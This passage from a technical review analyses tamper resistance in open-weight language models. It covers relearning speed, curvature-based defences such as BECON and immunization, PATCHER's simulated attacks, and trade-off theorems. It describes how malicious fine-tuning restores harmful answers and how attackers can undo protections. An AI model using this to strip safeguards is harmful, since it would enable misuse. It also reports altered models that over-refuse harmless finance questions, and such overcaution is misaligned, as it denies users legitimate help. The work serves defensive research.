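and the developer releases it with $a=0$. The output $Z$ is then 0 for every input. Someone who sees only $Z$ can do no better than guess the label, however cleverly they analyse it, so the mutual information between $Z$ and $Y$ is exactly zero.

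Now an attacker fine-tunes the model with squared loss. Since $Y=X$ and $X^2=1$, the loss on every example is

$$\tfrac12(aX-Y)^2=\tfrac12X^2(a-1)^2=\tfrac12(a-1)^2$$

The gradient is $a-1$, which equals $-1$ at release. One step with a learning rate of 1 changes $a$ to $0-(-1)=1$. The model now outputs $Z=X$, classifies every input correctly and has zero loss.

A certificate based only on mutual information must assign the same minimum number of retraining steps to every model with zero mutual information. One of those models needs only a single step, so the certificate cannot guarantee more than one step for any of them, which makes it useless even if most of the others are much harder to retrain.

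Relearning is fast because the input already contains the answer in a convenient form, and the model only has to start using it. The same may be true of a language model trained on filtered data if it has already learned most of what a forbidden task requires from ordinary chemistry and biology. The example can also include a separate parameter for a harmless task, trained only on harmless data. The attacker's step does not change that parameter, so the model regains the forbidden skill without losing the harmless one.

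### Different speeds with the same information

With a second parameter, a model that has zero information about the label can also learn very slowly. Let the output be $abX$. The model has zero information about the label at both $(a,b)=(0,1)$ and $(a,b)=(0,0)$, so the amount of information cannot distinguish the two cases. From $(0,1)$, one step of gradient descent reaches $(1,1)$ and solves the task. At $(0,0)$, both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never moves.

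The speed of relearning can also change even when the model keeps all the information. Rosati and colleagues consider a model whose only weight is its output. It trains on one harmful example, labeled $+1$ or $-1$, and several harmless examples labeled 0. For example, with nine harmless examples and a learning rate of 0.5, the final weight is half the harmful label if the harmful example comes last. If it comes first, the nine harmless updates shrink the weight to about a thousandth of the label. The weight has the same sign as the harmful label in both cases, so both models contain the same information about it.

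If an attacker then fine-tunes with a learning rate of 0.01, reducing the loss to 0.01 takes 126 steps when the harmful example came last in training and 195 when it came first. Training order can therefore slow relearning without removing anything, although the difference here is modest.

Rewriting a model's weights so that its outputs stay the same also leaves the information unchanged. Any guarantee based on information must therefore hold for the fastest-learning version that such rewriting can produce. Besides their *Deep Ignorance* experiment, Rosati and colleagues tested this on a small BERT language model. They removed one learned task, which lowered accuracy on that task from 91.7% to an average of 53.4% over three runs. The model needed 280 steps to relearn the task, but only 25 after they rewrote its weights, though this comparison comes from only one of the runs.

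The proof shows that information alone cannot guarantee slow relearning. A certificate of slow relearning would also have to limit the attacker's progress at every step of every allowed attack, which requires assumptions about the learning rate and how the gradients change during training. The proof doesn't imply that filtering or unlearning must reduce a model's usefulness.

### Slowing only chosen tasks

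After SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues proposed making curvature depend on the data, so that harmful training would be slow while honest users could still fine-tune. *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*, by Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues, followed in July 2026. A "distribution" here is the kind of data a task uses, and a finite-sample guarantee holds when the defender has only a limited number of examples. In their October paper, Rosati and colleagues group this work with SpecDef as changes to curvature that preserve outputs and carry guarantees that hold only under specified assumptions about the attack.

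A simple linear model shows what such a method has to achieve. Suppose the model has three input features, each with a curvature of 1, and a change to the weights raises the curvature for the first feature to one million. Harmful examples use the first and second features, while honest examples use the second and third. An attacker training on the harmful examples now has to use a tiny learning rate because of the first feature, and so learns the second very slowly. The honest examples use only features whose curvature is still 1, so the model learns them as fast as before.

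Real tasks are unlikely to separate so cleanly, and even a small overlap could make honest training much slower. If the first feature also appears in the honest data at one hundredth of its usual size, its curvature there is $0.01^2\times1{,}000{,}000=100$. The honest user's highest stable learning rate then falls by a factor of 100.

In 2025, *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* proposed treating harmful and harmless tasks differently. BECON, which Nguyen and colleagues published in November 2026, applies a similar idea to large language models and computes its protective terms only on harmful examples. One term penalizes the model if a small step along the harmful gradient would lower the harmful loss. Another raises the condition number, using an estimate of curvature that takes little compute. The method splits a batch of harmful examples into groups, computes a gradient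 for each group, and trains the model to make the largest gradient larger and the smallest smaller.

These aims partly conflict, because the first term favours small harmful gradients while the curvature estimate rewards one large gradient. BECON can still partly satisfy both if the gradients of different groups largely cancel when averaged. Nguyen and colleagues say the February limits are consistent with their analysis, since both imply that high curvature alone is not enough.

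## Which impossibility arguments carry over from inputs to weights

The proofs of 2026 don't settle whether tamper resistance has to make a model less useful. The arguments that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable come from research on image classifiers. Each starts from a premise about inputs and carries over only if a matching premise holds for weights.

| Argument | Premise for inputs | Counterpart for weights |
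|---|---|---|
| Conflicting features | The most accurate classifier needs features that an attacker can reverse | Harmless tasks need internal features that a harmful task also uses |
| Finite data | Robust classification takes more examples than ordinary classification | Resisting new attacks takes more simulated attacks than the defender has run |
| Forced sensitivity | Every nearly optimal predictor changes sharply within the budget | Fine-tuning has to turn two similar datasets into very different models |

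None of the theorems applies directly to weights, because the proofs are about labels, inputs and a budget ε. The reasoning may still carry over, but the evidence is stronger for some of the three counterparts than for others.

### Features that harmful and harmless tasks share

In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the last few points of accuracy depend on weak features that an attacker can reverse. Similarly, a harmless skill in a language model could depend on the same internal features as a harmful one. Removing those features, or making them hard to train, would then damage both skills.

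Dual-use biology is the obvious place where an impossibility argument might carry over to weights, since the same facts about a virus can help both a vaccine developer and someone planning an outbreak. Consistent with this, filtering out medical text and training against it in the DETER experiments damaged the model's performance on biology, the neighbouring subject, far more than on general text.

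Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found much less overlap when they targeted a behaviour, the writing of harmful answers. They gave each weight $W$ a score:

$$I(W)=W\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on a harmful answer. Setting the weight to zero changes this loss by about $-I(W)$, so a strongly negative score means the weight helps the model write such answers. Orgad and colleagues exempted the weights that matter most for ordinary instructions and set the remaining top-scoring weights to zero. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights was enough, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

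Each answer received a rating from 0 to 1 for how willingly and specifically the model helped with a harmful request. Under one family of prompts designed to get around refusals, the ratings of three models, which had been between 0.15 and 0.34, fell to 0.002 or less. Under very long prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's rating fell only from 0.43 to 0.24. Scores on general tests changed little. The largest drop was in following instructions, because the altered models refused too many requests, including some harmless questions about personal finance.

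When Orgad and colleagues used the same method to target the weights behind correct answers to trivia questions, they could not remove that factual knowledge without a proportionate loss elsewhere. The models that had lost the ability to write harmful answers could still recognize a harmful request and explain its risks. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, although some had the right form but little usable content. This fits earlier research, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, that describes fine-tuning as usually adding a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that stay in place.

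The premise of shared features therefore looks wrong for the willingness to help and at least partly right for knowledge. The evidence on knowledge is weaker because it comes from trivia rather than biology, and another method might separate what this one could not. Removing only the willingness is easy but of limited use against tampering, because it leaves the knowledge for an attacker to recover.

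Training can also change how much two skills overlap. The features in a photograph are fixed before anyone builds a classifier, but a language model's internal features come from its training. Orgad and colleagues found that harmful answers were easier to separate from other abilities in safety-trained models than in their pretrained versions. In checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, a separation that went beyond refusal appeared only once its developers began training it to prefer good answers to bad ones. The separation was clearer in larger models. A defender may therefore be able to reduce the conflict before release.

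Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad advice, for example about medicine, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. In one of their experiments, removing a small set of weights before fine-tuning reduced this spread, and the model still learned the narrow material. Learning the material and spreading the bad behavior to other questions can therefore depend on partly different weights.

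### Shared features in a linear model

In a linear model, the effect of shared features is easy to calculate. Zheng and colleagues did this in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* for a user who keeps a model's feature extractor fixed and trains only a linear classifier on top of it. If the extractor is a matrix $\theta$ and the loss is the squared error, the curvature is

$$H(\theta)=\theta^{\top}K\theta,\qquad K=X^{\top}X$$

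The matrix $X$ contains the user's examples, and $K$ records how large each input feature is in those examples and which features occur together. Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if it meets three conditions:

- The condition number for the harmful data is much higher with the extractor than without it.
- The condition number for the harmless data is no higher than without it.
- The model still does its original task about as well as before.

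Suppose a harmful task uses two uncorrelated features, each with a curvature of 1. At a learning rate of 1, a single step of gradient descent finds both weights. The defender then shrinks the first feature to a tenth of its size. Curvature depends on the square of a feature's size, so it falls to 0.01 for that feature, and the condition number rises to 100. One step still finds the second weight, but the error in the first now shrinks by only 1% per step. Reducing it to 1% of its starting value takes

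$$t=\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.99}\approx 460\ \text{steps}$$

Harmless tasks may or may not suffer, depending on the features they use:

| Task | Features used | Condition number | Steps to 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 (shrunken) and 2 | 100 | about 460 |
| Harmless, separate features | 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, one shared feature | 1 (shrunken) and 3 | 100 | about 460 |

Shrinking a feature by a factor of ten destroys no information, because a classifier can compensate with a weight ten times as large. The defence therefore leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged on every task and affects only the speed of learning.

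The protection is easy to undo in this example. An attacker who notices the small feature can multiply it by ten and finish in one step. The analysis excludes this by keeping the extractor fixed, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change the extractor too. Even without rescaling the feature, an attacker could cut the number of steps to about 230 by using a learning rate just under the stability limit of 2.

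Zheng and colleagues also identify a case in which selective slowing is impossible. If the harmful and harmless data vary most in the same directions, in the same order, no extractor can make the first condition number as high as possible and the second as low as possible. An elementary calculation extends this to data that are merely similar. Suppose that, after a common rescaling, the harmful data's curvature in every direction is between one and $c$ times the harmless data's. Then every linear extractor satisfies

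$$\kappa_{\text{harmful}}\le c\,\kappa_{\text{harmless}}$$

because the extractor can raise the largest harmful curvature to at most $c$ times the largest harmless one, and cannot push the smallest harmful curvature below the smallest harmless one. If $c$ is 2, a defender who wants a condition number of 100 for the harmful task has to accept at least 50 for the harmless one.

### Selective slowing in trained networks

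Real datasets often differ enough to leave some room for raising the harmful condition number while lowering the harmless one. Zheng and colleagues trained extractors on the ordinary loss plus one term for each of these goals. In a test on house sales, where the "harmful" task was predicting price and the harmless one was predicting plot size, the harmful condition number rose 19-fold and the harmless one fell to about a twentieth of its original value. The method also worked for all 90 task pairs they built from handwritten digits.

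They then altered the last layers of two ImageNet classifiers. They used two tasks as stand-ins for a harmful task, recognizing car models (Cars) and guessing the country where a photograph was taken (Country211).

| Network | Harmful task | Harmful condition number, relative to original | ImageNet condition number, relative to original | ImageNet accuracy, before | ImageNet accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
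| ResNet18 | Cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 68.2% | 62.4% |
| ResNet18 | Country211 | 3.3 | 0.40 | 68.2% | 65.0% |
| ViT | Cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| ViT | Country211 | 20.9 | 0.70 | 81.8% | 83.2% |

The vision transformer (ViT) became more accurate on ImageNet after immunization and gained more protection than ResNet18 did, which counts against a general rule that immunization lowers accuracy. ResNet18's 5.8-point loss on Cars is not clear evidence for the rule, because most of it may come from retraining the last layers rather than from the protection. An older method that failed to make the car task relatively harder also lowered accuracy, to 63.6%. The condition numbers for the harmful task rose by a factor of 2 to 21, a modest obstacle compared with the factor of 100 in the linear example.

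The BECON method of Nguyen and colleagues has a similar aim in a language model, Llama-2-7B. They measured capability at release and accuracy after harmless fine-tuning:

| Measure | Unprotected | BECON |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, at release | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods), at release | 38.9% | 42.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science), at release | 76.3% | 71.7% |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning), at release | 59.0% | 55.3% |
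| Film reviews, after fine-tuning | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| News topics, after fine-tuning | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| School mathematics, after fine-tuning | 18.2% | 16.0% |

The protected model learned to sort reviews and news articles at least as well as the unprotected one, but did slightly worse in mathematics. At release, it scored about four points lower on two of the four tests. After five passes over an attacker's data, 1.0% of its answers to malicious prompts were harmful, compared with 42.6% for TAR. The figure rose to 27.5% after 20 passes and 50.2% after 50, close to TAR's 55.1%. BECON shows that a defender can slow harmful learning for a while without slowing the learning of some dissimilar harmless tasks. It does not test a harmless task similar to the harmful one, where the linear analysis predicts a conflict.

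### Too few simulated attacks

Schmidt and colleagues proved that a robust classifier may need many more examples than an ordinary one, and later experiments reduced the accuracy loss by training on extra images. Similarly, tamper-resistance training might reduce a model's capability, or fail to make it resistant, because it simulates too few attacks. Casper and colleagues suggest that training against more diverse tampering, for longer or during pretraining, might make resistance generalize better.

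*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests the effect of longer simulated attacks with a method called PATCHER, which protects a model's refusals. PATCHER first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to minimize

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

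The loss $L_{\text{safe}}$ is low when the model gives safe answers to harmful requests. The first term measures this loss after the recorded change, and the second measures it on the model as released. The main experiments weighted both terms equally, with $\alpha=0.5$. After 15 rounds, the defender has simulated only 4,500 attack steps, compared with 48,000 for TAR, because each recorded change is used for 1,000 training steps. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

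The theory behind PATCHER explains why longer simulations should help. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the relative error in the direction that the defender's training follows is at most about

$$\eta\big(M_-T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big)$$

$T_{\text{train}}$ and $T_{\text{test}}$ are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks, $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and $G$ limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. Lengthening the simulation to match the real attack removes the second term. The first term remains because PATCHER uses the same approximation as TAR.

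In experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, simulations of 50 steps gave little protection. Protection improved quickly up to 300 steps and then levelled off. The real attacks lasted 2,000 steps and used a mixture of harmful examples and school mathematics. This table gives the share of requests in one test set, AdvBench, that the attacked model answered harmfully:

| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
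|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, also the source for the simulated attacks | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER lowered the share by 38 points when the attacker's examples came from the same collection as the simulated ones, but by only 5 points when they came from Toxic-DPO. On two other sets of test requests, it lowered the share by 10 and 14 points with Toxic-DPO. When the attacker used five times the simulated learning rate, the average share across all three test sets rose from 21% to 64%, compared with 80% after ordinary safety training.

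These results support part of the finite-data argument. More simulation increased resistance, so some earlier failures probably came from simulating too little. But in Schmidt and colleagues' theorem, the training examples come from the same distribution as the test examples, so collecting more of them eventually closes the gap. Simulated attacks are based on the defender's guess about which data and settings a later attacker will choose. Running the same simulation for longer cannot correct a wrong guess, which may be why the benefit levelled off.

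The effect on capability is harder to judge because the experiments measured it only after the attacker's fine-tuning, not at release. When the attacker's mixture contained ordinary instructions in place of mathematics, the PATCHER model scored 41.9% on MMLU and the model with ordinary safety training scored 35.7%. With programming instructions, the scores were 29.8% and 26.0%, both close to guessing. PATCHER therefore shows no loss after fine-tuning compared with ordinary safety training, but the comparison doesn't include a model without any safety training.

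Two other findings hint at a trade-off. Raising $\alpha$ steadily improved resistance, but at $\alpha=1$ the model sometimes produced incoherent answers. The PATCHER model also learned mathematics less well when users trained only a small set of added weights, a popular way to save memory. It scored 16.6% or 20.0%, depending on the number of added weights, compared with 29.6% when users trained all of the model's weights. However, the model with ordinary safety training scored only 16.0% with either number of added weights, so PATCHER may not be the cause.

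### Similar datasets lead to similar models

Bahmani's theorem is about predictors whose output changes sharply when the input changes slightly. In fine-tuning, the input is the user's dataset and the output is a new model. A defender wants harmless data to produce a useful model and harmful data to produce a useless one. If the two datasets are similar, fine-tuning has to turn a small difference in data into a large difference between models.

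An elementary calculation shows what this requires. It is an illustration and does not describe any particular network. Suppose an honest user trains on loss $A$ and an attacker on loss $B$, both starting from the released weights and taking steps of size $\eta$. At any given weights, the two gradients differ by at most $\delta$ (no longer PATCHER's weight change), and the curvature of $A$ is at most $L$ in size. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the two models after $t$ steps. The next step can add to this distance in two ways:

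- The two models are at different weights. Even if both users trained on $A$, their gradients could therefore differ by up to $Ld_t$.
- The losses are different, which adds at most $\delta$ to the difference between the gradients.

Together, these give

$$d_{t+1}\le(1+\eta L)\,d_t+\eta\delta$$

Both models start from the same weights, so $d_0=0$, and adding up the steps gives

$$d_t\le\frac{\delta}{L}\Big((1+\eta L)^t-1\Big)$$

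With $\eta=0.01$ and $\delta=0.01$, the limits are:

| Curvature limit $L$ | Steps | Largest possible distance between the models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 500 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 13.8 |

If the gradients have length about 1, then in 100 steps each user can move the weights by a distance of up to 1. In the first row, the two models still end at most 0.017 apart, so they will behave almost identically unless the outputs are extremely sensitive to the weights. A defence can separate similar tasks only through sharp curvature or over many steps.

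The limit is conditional, and it is weak for long training runs because it grows exponentially with the number of steps. Over hundreds of steps on a sharply curved loss, it exceeds any distance that real fine-tuning covers and no longer rules anything out. The proof behind PATCHER contains the same growth factor, where it limits how much a simulated attack changes as the defender's training moves the starting weights.

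A defender can also try to make $\delta$ larger. SEAM makes the two gradients oppose each other, and BECON shrinks the harmful one. Both methods need examples of the harmful data in advance. Neither can help when the honest user and the attacker have the same data, because $\delta$ is then zero and the two models are identical, regardless of the curvature or the length of training. A vaccine laboratory and a terrorist who fine-tune on the same virology papers in the same way get the same model. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) describes a related tension in open-weight models, which malicious users can often steer with much the same interventions as well-meaning users.

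Separating nearly identical datasets would also make fine-tuning unpredictable for honest users whose data lie near the dividing line, because a small change in the data could decide whether they get a useful model or a ruined one. Tamirisa and colleagues warn about a practical case, in which otherwise harmless data contain restricted material.

### Differences between the two settings

The proof by Tsipras and colleagues relies on a fixed perturbation budget, because an attacker with a large enough budget could corrupt any feature. An attacker who modifies weights has no such limit and can even add layers, which is how the attacker in the linear-cost theorem overcomes high curvature. A trade-off theorem for weights would therefore have to relate the loss of usefulness to the number of steps and the amount of data and computation the attacker uses.

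The cost of training another model from scratch, which Henderson and colleagues used as their baseline, limits that spending. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who can afford to do this or to copy the model's abilities into a new model. Once tampering costs more than these alternatives, further resistance gains the defender nothing, so there is no reason to give up usefulness for it. Image classifiers have no equivalent limit, because someone who wants a particular classifier to misread a road sign gains nothing by training a different one.

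A trade-off theorem for weights would also have to cover how well the model can later be fine-tuned for harmless tasks. A theorem that covered only the model's capability at release would leave out most of the utility lost with a method such as SpecDef. Zheng and colleagues' definition includes later learning, but only for one harmless task that the defender knows in advance.

If "harmless" covers every task a user might choose, the linear model has an unavoidable loss. Its curvature, $\theta^{\top}K\theta$, depends on the examples but not on their labels. Anyone who trains on the harmful examples with labels for a harmless task, such as building a filter that detects dangerous text, has the same condition number as the attacker. An extractor that slows the attacker will therefore also slow this user whenever the filter needs the shrunken feature.
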